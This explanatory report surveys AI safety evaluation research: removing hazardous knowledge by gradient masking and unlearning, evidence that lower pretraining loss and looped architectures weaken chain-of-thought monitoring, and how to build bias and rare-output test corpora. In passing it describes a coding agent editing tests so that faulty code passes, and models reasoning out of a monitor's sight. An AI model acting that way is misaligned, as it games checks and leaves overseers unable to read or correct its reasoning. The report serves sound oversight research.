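Filters make mistakes, and a document that a filter misses teaches the model like any other. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to limit the damage by reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Their method, selective gradient masking, works like this:

1. Before training, the developer sets aside a few of the model's internal units for the subject.
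2. When the model trains on text labeled as belonging to the subject, only the reserved units change.
3. On some of the other text, the reserved units are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On the remaining text, which may include mislabeled documents, the whole model trains normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

The method helps with mislabeled text because, once the reserved units have specialized, they also pick up most of what the model learns from unlabeled text on the same subject. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove and 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabeled. After they removed the reserved units, the model's loss on Spanish was what ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have produced, which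 is 0.7% of the unlabeled amount.

In a more realistic test, they trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table reports each model's compute penalty, the share of training that an unfiltered model could skip and still match that model's loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the unfiltered one.

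| Text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they were trained on other articles in place of the removed biology. Masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighboring subjects than the strict filter. The difference between 95% and 99% is larger than it looks, because 95% means matching the loss with 5% of the compute and 99% means matching it with 1%. The difference is also uncertain, because the conversion from loss to compute uses a power law, $L = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, fitted to only four models. The smallest used about 2% of the compute of the largest, so the 1% lies outside the fitted range.

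With a power law, a modest difference in loss can produce a large penalty. If $\beta$ were 0.1, a loss 35% above the baseline's would correspond to a 95% penalty. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for WMDP to give meaningful results, so they have no benchmark score to compare with these figures. They also warn that loss may not reflect what a model can do.

They did rule out two ways the loss could have exaggerated how much knowledge was removed. Zeroing part of a model can make it assign extremely low probabilities to the field's terms, which raises the loss even if much of the knowledge is intact. So before measuring the loss, they trained a simple correction that shifts the probability of each vocabulary entry up or down. They also checked the loss on individual tokens and found moderate increases on many of them, so the higher average did not come from a few extreme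 values.

Roland and colleagues extended the approach to several subjects. Their method adds a small module for each subject, which a developer can keep for trusted users and delete for everyone else. They trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module raised the loss on its subject about as much as never training on that subject, and the loss on general text stayed close to the baseline's. In a test with 400-million-parameter models where half the data had no labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for their method and 0.85 for filtering. On general text, it was 0.96 for their method and 0.99 for filtering.

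They also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that removal became more effective with scale, as Rathi and Radford had found for filtering. But Roland and colleagues point out that this holds only relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, and that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A developer could therefore report a larger compute penalty with each generation while its models also got better at those subjects.

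According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, none of the company's production models use the method, and the evidence so far concerns next-token prediction, not real tasks. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. It trains selected experts on the hazardous text and keeps them switched off for general text, so a developer can later remove them.

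### Unlearning can hide knowledge without removing it

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, separates methods that aim to remove knowledge from those that only aim to keep it out of the model's output. It describes complete, irreversible removal as hard to guarantee. Loss can be high right after unlearning whether the knowledge has been removed or only kept out of the output.

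Rathi and Radford's results show that this loss can mislead. They compared their filtered models with one treated by RMU, a leading unlearning method that disrupts the model's internal representation of a subject. The unlearned model had a substantially higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, so on loss alone it appeared to know the least. But when all the models trained further on medical text, its loss dropped steeply almost at once. At 1.8 billion parameters, it caught up with the unfiltered model after one-thirteenth as much text as the model trained without medical tokens needed, apparently because most of the knowledge was still there. Shilov and colleagues found a sevenfold difference between RMU and their own method.

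Roland and colleagues' stories give a similar picture for MaxEnt, an unlearning method that pushes a model towards uncertainty about a subject. These are average compute ratios on the removed topics:

| Method | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Removable modules | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

After a little further training, the unlearned model was almost level with one that had read everything. The others recovered too, but less.

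Question-answering tests can be just as misleading. In *Deep Ignorance*, models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice version of WMDP than models trained on filtered data. But the effect of circuit breaking faded quickly with further training, even on unrelated text. The effect of filtering lasted more than ten times longer than that of the methods applied after training.

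Other studies mostly agree. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found signs in several languages that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors. Standard unlearning had mainly suppressed the usual phrasing of the answers and left the facts largely intact. In such cases, an answer's routine opening words can raise its average loss, so evaluators should separately check the loss on the tokens that carry the fact.

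Retraining doesn't always fully restore unlearned knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026), retrained models improved a great deal but stayed below their original level, especially if they had unlearned a lot. Some unlearning may do lasting damage to the knowledge, or the retraining may have been too weak to restore it all.

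A developer who claims to have removed knowledge should therefore show the loss curve over a fixed amount of further training, alongside the same curve for a model that never saw the data. If the treated model learns the subject much faster, it probably kept much of the knowledge. Similar curves are better evidence of removal, but only for the amount and kind of training tested. Roland and colleagues expect that even filtered models would partly recover with substantially more data.

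### False alarms and false comfort

*Style.* A model can have a high loss on virology papers because it has read few papers of any kind. If the model that scored 1.25 is also 0.15 nats worse than expected on botany papers, it probably lacks practice with citations and section headings, and there is no sign that it lacks virology knowledge in particular. Conversely, a model trained on many harmless papers might gain 0.15 nats from knowing the format and score a normal 1.10, even though its developer filtered out virology. To address this, Roland and colleagues included general scientific papers in every model's training data and converted them to text in the same way as the specialist papers. An evaluator who can't control the training data can at least test the model on harmless papers in the same format.

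Most of a virology paper is ordinary biology, and a model trained on medical text will predict much of it well. A low loss on such papers is therefore weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Removing the shared knowledge as well weakens the model on neighboring subjects, where the strict filter had a 67% penalty. Filters are also imprecise. On one of O'Brien and colleagues' test sets, their list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

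*Information supplied at run time.* A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it after finding it in a search. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well, although they had never learned the material. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the passages, but every defense failed when the researchers combined this test with further training.

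O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search can find the information, a person could also find it without the model, so the model may add little. That is more reassuring for a single fact than for material that someone would need help to understand and combine. An online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work raised the concern that models might work out missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that the developer of a closed model could still monitor what the model reads and step in before it gives dangerous instructions. The developer can't do this for a model that anyone can download. For both kinds of model, the base model's loss is the same with and without a search tool, so an evaluator has to test the finished system with the tools its users will have.

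## Lower loss and reasoning that is not written out

Tests before release can't cover everything a model will do, so developers also monitor models in use, partly by reading the chain of thought (CoT) that a model writes before it answers or acts. Models built on a base model with lower loss tend to solve harder problems without writing a CoT, which leaves developers less reasoning to read. In this respect, safety tends to get worse as loss falls.

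### What written reasoning gives a monitor

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the typical monitoring arrangement, in which one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text behind them. Actions alone can be ambiguous. A coding agent that edits a test file may be correcting a mistake in the test or making its own faulty program pass, and its reasoning often shows which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) covered 13 evaluations and found that, in almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

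*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought might be informative. A model may need to write down its reasoning to solve the task, or it may just tend to do so. The need comes from the design of the transformer. For each token, information passes once through the layers, from bottom to top, and a result at the top can return to the bottom only as a written token. If a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of an argument, an argument of 300 consecutive steps takes at least three passes, so the model has to write something down along the way.

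A model with more no-CoT capability can solve harder problems without written reasoning, so it needs to write less. It may still tend to write its reasoning out, but Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring less robust when it relies on this tendency rather than on need. They also note that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

### What OpenAI found

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) provides the main evidence on loss. In the study, no-CoT capability, which is how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, closely tracked improvements in pretraining. Lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes both improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase CoT controllability, which is how well a model can control what its reasoning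 shows.

OpenAI expressed no-CoT capability as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can do without visible reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, had earlier estimated such horizons from easy mathematics problems, using a method that METR developed for longer tasks. The evaluator fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a person needs, a curve of this kind is

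$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 25 minutes and $\beta = 1$, the model would succeed on 83% of five-minute tasks and 20% of 100-minute tasks.

The human times are a weak point. Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical entrant in a mathematics competition would take on each problem. If every estimate were double the true time, the horizon would also be doubled, although its proportional growth from one model to the next would be the same.

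The OpenAI study calls its two measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability but concludes that, together, they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. The caution is justified, because testing what a model can do without writing out its reasoning doesn't show how much it writes when it can. More direct tests also suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model scored lower than earlier models on the company's standard monitorability tests. AISI also found in its pre-release tests that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

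### Evidence from more models

OpenAI's result covers only one company. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence from elsewhere and found that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how capable the finished model is without a chain of thought.

Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) lists the post's figures, but Barlark is a satirical site written by an AI model and so a poor authority for exact numbers. By its account, the post estimates that OpenAI's internal model can do a task that takes a person 25 minutes without visible reasoning, with error bars from 15 to 50 minutes, and that hour-long tasks will follow by 2027 if the trend holds. That forecast is very uncertain, because the task length would have to grow by only a fifth to reach an hour if it is now 50 minutes,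 but double twice if it is 15.

Outsiders also have trouble making a model answer without writing out its reasoning, because public access doesn't always let them switch reasoning off. According to Barlark, the post excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of samples, and it marked any sample with reasoning as wrong. A model that would get half its answers right but reasons on a tenth of the samples would therefore score about 45%. This scoring understates what such models can do, and the cutoff excludes the models most inclined to write out their reasoning.

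The post's check covered 25 open-weight models, with perplexity estimated on one alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. If the relationship holds across developers, and not only in OpenAI's own series, one company's habits are unlikely to explain it. Some scatter is to be expected, since models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

### Models above the trend, and looping

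Barlark reports that GPT-6 Astra is about 6.6 standard deviations above a trend fitted to earlier models on one benchmark, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is about 8 above the trend on another. Astra looks normal in OpenAI's own chart, but OpenAI included it when fitting the line, which moved the line closer to it.

Numbers that large may overstate the certainty of the result, because Astra's loss is well below that of earlier models and a fitted line is less reliable outside the range of its data. Suppose ten earlier models had losses spread evenly between 0.84 and 0.94, and the new one has 0.76. The uncertainty of the prediction is then about 1.7 times the scatter around the line. If the 6.6 is a multiple of that scatter, the gap is about four standard errors of the prediction. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but a slightly curved relationship could produce a gap that size.

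The post's explanation is architecture. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times for each token. If $L_{\text{loop}}$ layers repeat $T$ times and $L_{\text{fixed}}$ layers run once, the effective depth is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = L_{\text{fixed}} + T\,L_{\text{loop}}$$

More loops let a model take more consecutive steps before it has to write anything, without adding parameters. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that looping can in theory replace a substantial part of a chain of thought. It also argues that next-token prediction may not teach a model to use the loops this way, because the training text gives no feedback on the hidden steps.

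In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied only the number of loops in two small open models from the Ouro family, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. The larger has 48 layers, so its effective depth is 192 at the default of four loops and 384 at eight. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as a user's guess, and a monitor checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on it.

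Their score adjusts for questions that the model could have answered anyway. If a model gets 80% right with the guess and 20% without it, at least three quarters of the right answers depended on the guess. If the monitor finds the guess credited in 60% of the right answers, the score is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. These are the smaller model's scores on the three tasks where monitorability fell, under one of the two stress tests:

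| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores hardly changed or followed a different pattern. The share of problems solved stayed about the same on most tasks, and changes in it were almost uncorrelated with changes in monitorability (−0.13), so greater capability doesn't explain the drops. But when Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, they found no evidence that the looped models were less monitorable overall. That comparison is noisier because the models also differed in data and post-training. Looping may well account for Astra's position above the line, but the experiment on small models only partly supports this and didn't measure no-CoT capability.

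### A causal link or a shared trend

Loss and no-CoT capability both improve over time and with scale. They would be correlated even if they had nothing else in common.

There is good reason to expect models with lower loss to be better at reasoning they don't write out, because in pretraining they have to predict each token without writing notes first. If a text reads "The train left at 14:50 and took 95 minutes, so it arrived at", the author has done a sum without showing it, and a model that can do the same sum internally will give "16:25" a higher probability. Training for lower loss therefore trains no-CoT reasoning directly. How strong this effect is remains unclear, because few tokens are like this one. A model can also lower its loss by learning more names or a better sense of style, and we have no reason to expect that to help with arithmetic.

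Controlled experiments partly separate the explanations. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find a person's birth year by following one link in the text and then looking up the year. Signs of this ability first appeared at 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, with accuracy of only about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over other models. More pretraining therefore seems to produce silent reasoning, but slowly, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of loss from that of model size.

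In a 2025 study, OpenAI trained a family of models over a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and gave each the same reinforcement learning tasks, which removed differences in post-training as another explanation. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But the larger models were also deeper, so depth could explain the result just as well as lower loss. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend. It also measured monitorability itself, which could depend on more than no-CoT capability.

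OpenAI's loss curve offers a further test because it bends. As Cotra and Denain reported, the loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026. Suppose the horizon depends on the loss $L$ in this way, with $a$ and $b$ constant:

$$\ln h = a - bL$$

Growth in the horizon should then have sped up sevenfold too. If the horizon had been doubling every 14 months, it should now double every two months. If it kept its old pace, the earlier correlation was probably a shared trend. A matching speed-up would be weaker evidence, because a new architecture introduced around then could have improved both loss and the horizon. Extra code in the training data could also make OpenAI's code-based loss fall faster with little effect on mathematics done without written reasoning.

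Developers could get a clearer answer from models they train for the purpose:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one pretraining run | Size, architecture, data source | Loss, amount of training |
| A small model trained for long and a large one trained briefly | Loss, data source | Size, depth, amount of training |
| A looped and an ordinary model | Loss, data source | Architecture |

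If no-CoT capability rises steadily through a single training run, release date and model size can't explain the rise. The other two rows would show whether loss is enough to predict it. Xia and colleagues found that models of different sizes had similar general abilities at equal perplexity, but no-CoT reasoning may be an exception because a deeper model can carry out more steps before it outputs a token.

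The regression Ivanov used for general capability would also work here for existing models, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the capability index. It would estimate how much the horizon grows each year among models with the same loss. The estimate would be rough, because there are only a few dozen models and they mostly improved together.

### Why a constant loss would not stop it

Even if lower loss causes more silent reasoning, it is not the only cause. According to Barlark, the LessWrong post concludes that stopping the growth of no-CoT capability would probably require stopping improvements in perplexity, but that this wouldn't be enough.

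Architecture is the clearest gap in using loss to track no-CoT capability. If the Astra models are far above the trend because of looping, a developer can gain no-CoT capability by adding loops without changing the loss. Post-training is another gap, since it leaves the pretraining loss unchanged. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models kept improving at about half the usual pace at constant loss, but this finding concerns general capability, and it is unknown how much of the gain carries over to answers without reasoning.

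Average loss can also hide a large improvement in reasoning that is not written out, because few tokens depend on a calculation that the author left out. Slightly worse predictions of names or punctuation could cancel out a large gain on those tokens and leave the loss unchanged.

Developers have some ways to compensate. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, shortened a model's reasoning until it became less informative. Further post-training then recovered 56% of the average drop in monitorability on a set of science questions. Monitors can also read a model's internal activations. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes this as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring.

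draganover asks every frontier developer to publish its models' no-CoT time horizons alongside their perplexities, as OpenAI has done. The horizons should come with the number of loops and the rules for handling samples in which the model reasoned anyway, since either could shift a model's position on the chart without any change in its loss.

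## Building a test corpus for a safety question

General text is a poor test of honesty, bias or refusals because few of its tokens bear on them. An evaluator can instead build a corpus in which most tokens bear on the behavior in question, but only careful design and testing will show whether a model's score on that corpus predicts the behavior.

### Name the behavior first

The evaluator should start with a behavior that someone could count. "Bias" is too vague, while "gives an identical job application a lower score when the surname is less prestigious" is specific enough.

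Even a clear question can have several measures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know how often models would give instructions for making dangerous substances such as chlorine gas. They used three measures:

1. The probability of one fixed sentence that contains the instructions.
2. The probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it.
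3. The share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere.

The first two take a single pass through the model. But the first misses the same instructions when they are worded differently, and the second matters mainly if a user can write the start of the model's reply. The third is closest to the real harm, but it takes many samples per question.

### Choose the text

Magnusson and colleagues divided Paloma into 546 domains, including subreddits, academic fields and programming languages, because a single average hides the differences between them. One of their models had a perplexity of 391,171 on arXiv papers from one collection and 14 on academic papers from another, although the collections overlap. The arXiv text was full of LaTeX, the markup scientists use for formulas, and the model had trained only on filtered web pages. An evaluator who used the first collection to test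 scientific knowledge would mostly have measured familiarity with LaTeX.

Document length can mislead in the same way. Paloma includes posts from two forums known for hate speech, Gab and 4chan. Perplexity was higher on Gab than on 4chan, probably because Gab posts are short and give a model little context, while the 4chan texts are long threads. Documents in different parts of a corpus should therefore be similar in length.

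Average loss can also fall while loss on some domains rises. As training went from about 20 to 150 billion tokens, one model's loss rose on 65 domains and another's on 43. The second model got worse at predicting text from a dating advice forum, perhaps because filters had removed pages with sexual terms from its training data.

Studies of detoxification, which trains or steers a model to produce less offensive text, found a similar effect that harms particular groups. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied several methods to GPT-2 and measured its perplexity on inoffensive tweets. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what they call White-aligned English (an increase of 0.74 nats per token) and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities (1.46 nats per token). Before detoxification, perplexity was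 about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. The strongest setting of another method raised that ratio to almost 400.

Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labeled examples these methods rely on. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for offensive language, and many offensive comments mention minorities, so the methods steer models away from both the dialect and mentions of minorities.

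*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found the same pattern in models trained on filtered web text. It also cites an estimate that African-American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4. Even a large rise in loss on this dialect would therefore barely move the average, and an evaluator would need a separate test set to notice it.

Evaluators can also use data to choose the text. In *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024) measured the losses of 90 public models on 9,841 web domains and looked for domains where models with lower loss did better on a given benchmark. To test the method, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the models and predicted their ranking from the others. The predictions were generally accurate, but less so for models trained on unusual data, such as code or the output of GPT-4.

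Thrush and colleagues used the method to select training data, but an evaluator could replace the benchmark with a safety measure, such as how often each model lies. The main danger is that some domains will correlate with the measure by chance. If none of 9,841 domains were related to lying, about 490 would still be significant at the usual 5% level. A good safeguard is to check predictions for models that weren't used to select the domains, as Thrush and colleagues did.

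Choosing text for its subject is less reliable. For instance, draganover's test text came from an alignment team, so a low loss on it means that a model can predict how alignment researchers write, but the model could still deceive its users.

### Choose between plain loss and paired texts

Plain loss suits questions about coverage, such as whether a model can handle a dialect or knows a field. Even then, the evaluator should look separately at the words that matter to the question, because common words can dominate the total. In one model that Magnusson and colleagues analyzed, 5% of vocabulary entries, mostly common ones, accounted for about half the total loss.

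A comparison of paired texts suits questions about what a model favors. The evaluator writes two versions of a sentence that differ in one respect and compares their log-likelihoods. Take these two sentences:

- John repaired the old boiler in the church hall before lunch on Friday.
- Joan repaired the old boiler in the church hall before lunch on Friday.

Suppose a model gives the first a log-probability of −40.3 and the second −42.1. The difference is 1.8 nats, and $e^{1.8}$ is about 6, so the model considers the first sentence six times as probable. This looks like a stereotype about who repairs boilers, but the gap could have another cause:

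| | Name | Remaining words | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | −5.0 | −35.3 | −40.3 |
| Joan | −6.9 | −35.2 | −42.1 |

The whole gap here comes from the names. John is more common than Joan in the training text, so the model assigns it a higher probability at the start of any sentence. After the name, the model assigns the repair a slightly higher probability for Joan than for John.

Sentence length can produce the same gap. Suppose the two log-probabilities belong to sentences of 20 and 21 tokens. The average loss is then 2.015 nats per token for the first and 2.005 for the second, so the model predicts the second slightly better per token. One extra token of ordinary difficulty explains the gap in the totals. Dividing by length doesn't fully solve the problem, because a tokenizer may split a rare name into several pieces, and the later pieces are often easy to predict, which lowers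 the average.

Scoring only the words that both sentences share is safer. In a left-to-right model, the word that differs should come early, because the words before it have the same probability in both versions and don't affect the comparison.

### What went wrong with the stereotype tests

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, both from 2020, are well-known tests of this kind. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia et al., 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, written by American crowdworkers, about nine kinds of bias, including race, age and disability. One sentence in each pair is about a disadvantaged group, and the other replaces that group with an advantaged one. The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model assigns a higher likelihood to the more stereotypical sentence, and the target is 50%. To reduce the effect of word frequency, *CrowS-Pairs* scores only the words that both sentences share.

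StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the description, as in "My mother is very overbearing" and "My mother is very accomplished". According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), each item also has an unrelated option to check the model's general language ability. In the single-sentence items, StereoSet compares the probabilities of the changed words, so a common adjective has an advantage over a rare one.

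The three models that Nangia and colleagues tested on CrowS-Pairs scored 60.5%, 64.1% and 67.0%. With 1,508 pairs, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain these results. The scores for single categories are less certain. One model scored 61.7% on disability, but that category has only 60 pairs, so the standard error is 6.5 points.

The larger problem is what the pairs measure. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined random samples of 100 pairs from CrowS-Pairs and from each of StereoSet's two parts:

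| | No faults | No faults, or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| StereoSet, single sentences | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, sentence after a context | 0% | 9% |

The basic faults include spelling mistakes and sentences of very different lengths. Even if all of these were corrected, at least 90% of the sampled pairs would still have a more serious fault. Some pairs contain no stereotype, such as one about whether a Scottish or an American horse would win a race. The StereoSet item that gave the paper its title is labeled as a test of racial bias, but its context sentence is about liking Norwegian salmon. In other pairs, one version is more natural regardless of what a model has learned about the group. In a pair meant to test disability bias, for example, a construction worker's "wheelbarrow" is more likely to get stuck in gravel than a "wheelchair".

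Nangia and colleagues compared their dataset, CrowS-Pairs, with StereoSet by having crowdworkers check a sample of pairs from each. The crowdworkers accepted 80% of the CrowS-Pairs sample and 62% of the StereoSet sample. But the questions were whether a stereotype was present and which sentence was more stereotypical, and a pair can pass that check even if its sentences also differ in other ways. Agreement among annotators is therefore weak evidence that a pair isolates one cause.

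Blodgett and colleagues also question the 50% target. A good predictor should assign a higher probability to a true statement than to a false one, and some of the supposed stereotypes are true, such as the claim that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim. The percentage doesn't measure whether a model would ever write either sentence.

Later users of a test corpus can bring back problems that its original design avoided. Nangia and colleagues developed their CrowS-Pairs scoring for models that fill in blanks, and they knew of no practical equivalent for models that predict the next token. The tool described in *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) applies CrowS-Pairs by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, so word frequency affects the result again.

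### Control for general ability

Two models' scores can differ simply because one predicts language better. In the experiment by Nangia and colleagues, the model with the lowest bias score was also the smallest and the weakest on most other tasks. It may have been less biased or just have learned less about what people commonly write.

StereoSet's developers tried to account for ability by combining two numbers. *LIBRA* (2025) gives the formula:

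$$\text{iCAT} = \text{lms} \times \frac{\min(\text{ss},\,100-\text{ss})}{50}$$

Here lms is the percentage of items on which a model prefers a meaningful option to the unrelated one, and ss is the percentage on which it prefers the stereotype. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 scores 72, and so does one with an lms of 80 and an ss of 55. The second model is less biased but worse at language. Evaluators should report the two numbers separately because this difference isn't visible in the combined score.

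When an evaluator has a model from before and after a change, the best control is to compare both versions on the same documents, as *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* did. Its unfiltered model had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), but filtering raised the loss more on the text about Hispanic Americans. Measuring the change within each group controls for how hard the texts were to begin with.

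For unrelated models, the evaluator can check whether the score still predicts the behavior among models with similar general loss, much as one compares loss on hazardous text with the value expected from general ability. One way is a partial correlation:

$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose loss on a special corpus has a correlation of 0.60 with how often models give harmful advice, and general loss has a correlation of 0.95 with the special-corpus loss and 0.60 with harmful advice. After controlling for general loss, the correlation between special-corpus loss and harmful advice is only 0.12, so the special corpus adds little to what general loss already predicts.

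This problem is probably common. In one collection of already heavily filtered web text, Thrush and colleagues found that the correlations between domain losses and an average of 22 benchmarks all lay between 0.23 and 0.33, which gave little reason to prefer one domain over another.

### Validate the score against behavior

For the detoxified models, the perplexity gap corresponded to a difference in quality that people could see. Xu and colleagues showed crowdworkers the start of a tweet and two continuations, one from the original GPT-2 and one from a detoxified version. Detoxification did more damage to the topic, fluency and style of the continuations when the tweet was in African-American English.

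A small gap is much weaker evidence. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* proves this for systems that filter a model's output. If the filter accepts every possible text at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, it can raise the loss on a text of $n$ tokens by at most $-\ln(\varepsilon)/n$ nats per token. For example, a filter that rejects each text about actresses 99% of the time and accepts everything else makes each of those texts at most 100 times less probable, which adds at most 4.6 nats to the loss. On a text of 100 tokens, that is at most 0.046 nats per token, even though the system has almost stopped writing about actresses.

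Stereotype scores have a poor record of predicting bias in use. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers, and found that their bias scores tracked bias in applications only in very restricted settings. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 language models, using StereoSet among other tests, and also found no dependable relationship, even after correcting for noise and for mismatches between the measures.

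The relationship can be stronger when the test text closely matches the application. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 comparison using words from the application tests. The correlation was then moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but close to zero for detecting hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation vanished ($r^2 = 0.025$) when the researchers measured the bias score on a different dataset. A score is therefore validated only for the text and task on which researchers tested it.

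*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short bias tests with more realistic writing tasks. The short tests measured whether seven models linked occupations with men or women, and two of these tests used next-word probabilities. The models then wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for people learning English. The model that looked least biased on the short tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to be least biased on the writing tasks. Bias on one writing task was also largely uncorrelated with bias on the others, so even a realistic test may not predict behavior on a different task. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

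More recent models show a similar gap between what a model associates with a group and how it treats the group's members. Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, had eight models divide 100 points between levels of social status for people with various Chilean surnames. The models then scored applications for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid that differed only in surname. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned 62 more points to high status for elite surnames than for common ones, but its decisions hardly differed between the two groups. The study also included rare surnames without elite status, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the associations.

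Across the eight models, the correlation between association and unequal treatment was 0.20. This is weak evidence, because with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.79. Most of the models also treated the groups almost equally, which left little variation to predict. The Gemini result is more informative because it shows that a strong association need not affect decisions. However, these associations were measured from percentages the models generated, and log-probabilities might behave differently.

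### Forecast rare outputs from their probabilities

Log-likelihoods can be more useful when the text they score is the unwanted output. Jones and colleagues used log-likelihoods of this kind to forecast failures too rare to show up in an ordinary test. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%, but a test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly find none.

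Their method first measures how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output. It then estimates how the probability for the worst query grows with the number of queries. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one query in $n$ reaches, their forecast has the form

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where the constants $C$ and $k$ come from the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. Suppose $-\ln Q$ is 12 for 100 queries and 9 for 1,000, so it falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase. The worst query then produces the unwanted output about once in 160,000 tries among 100 queries and once in 8,000 among 1,000. The formula predicts once in about 850 tries among 10,000 queries and once in 160 among 100,000.

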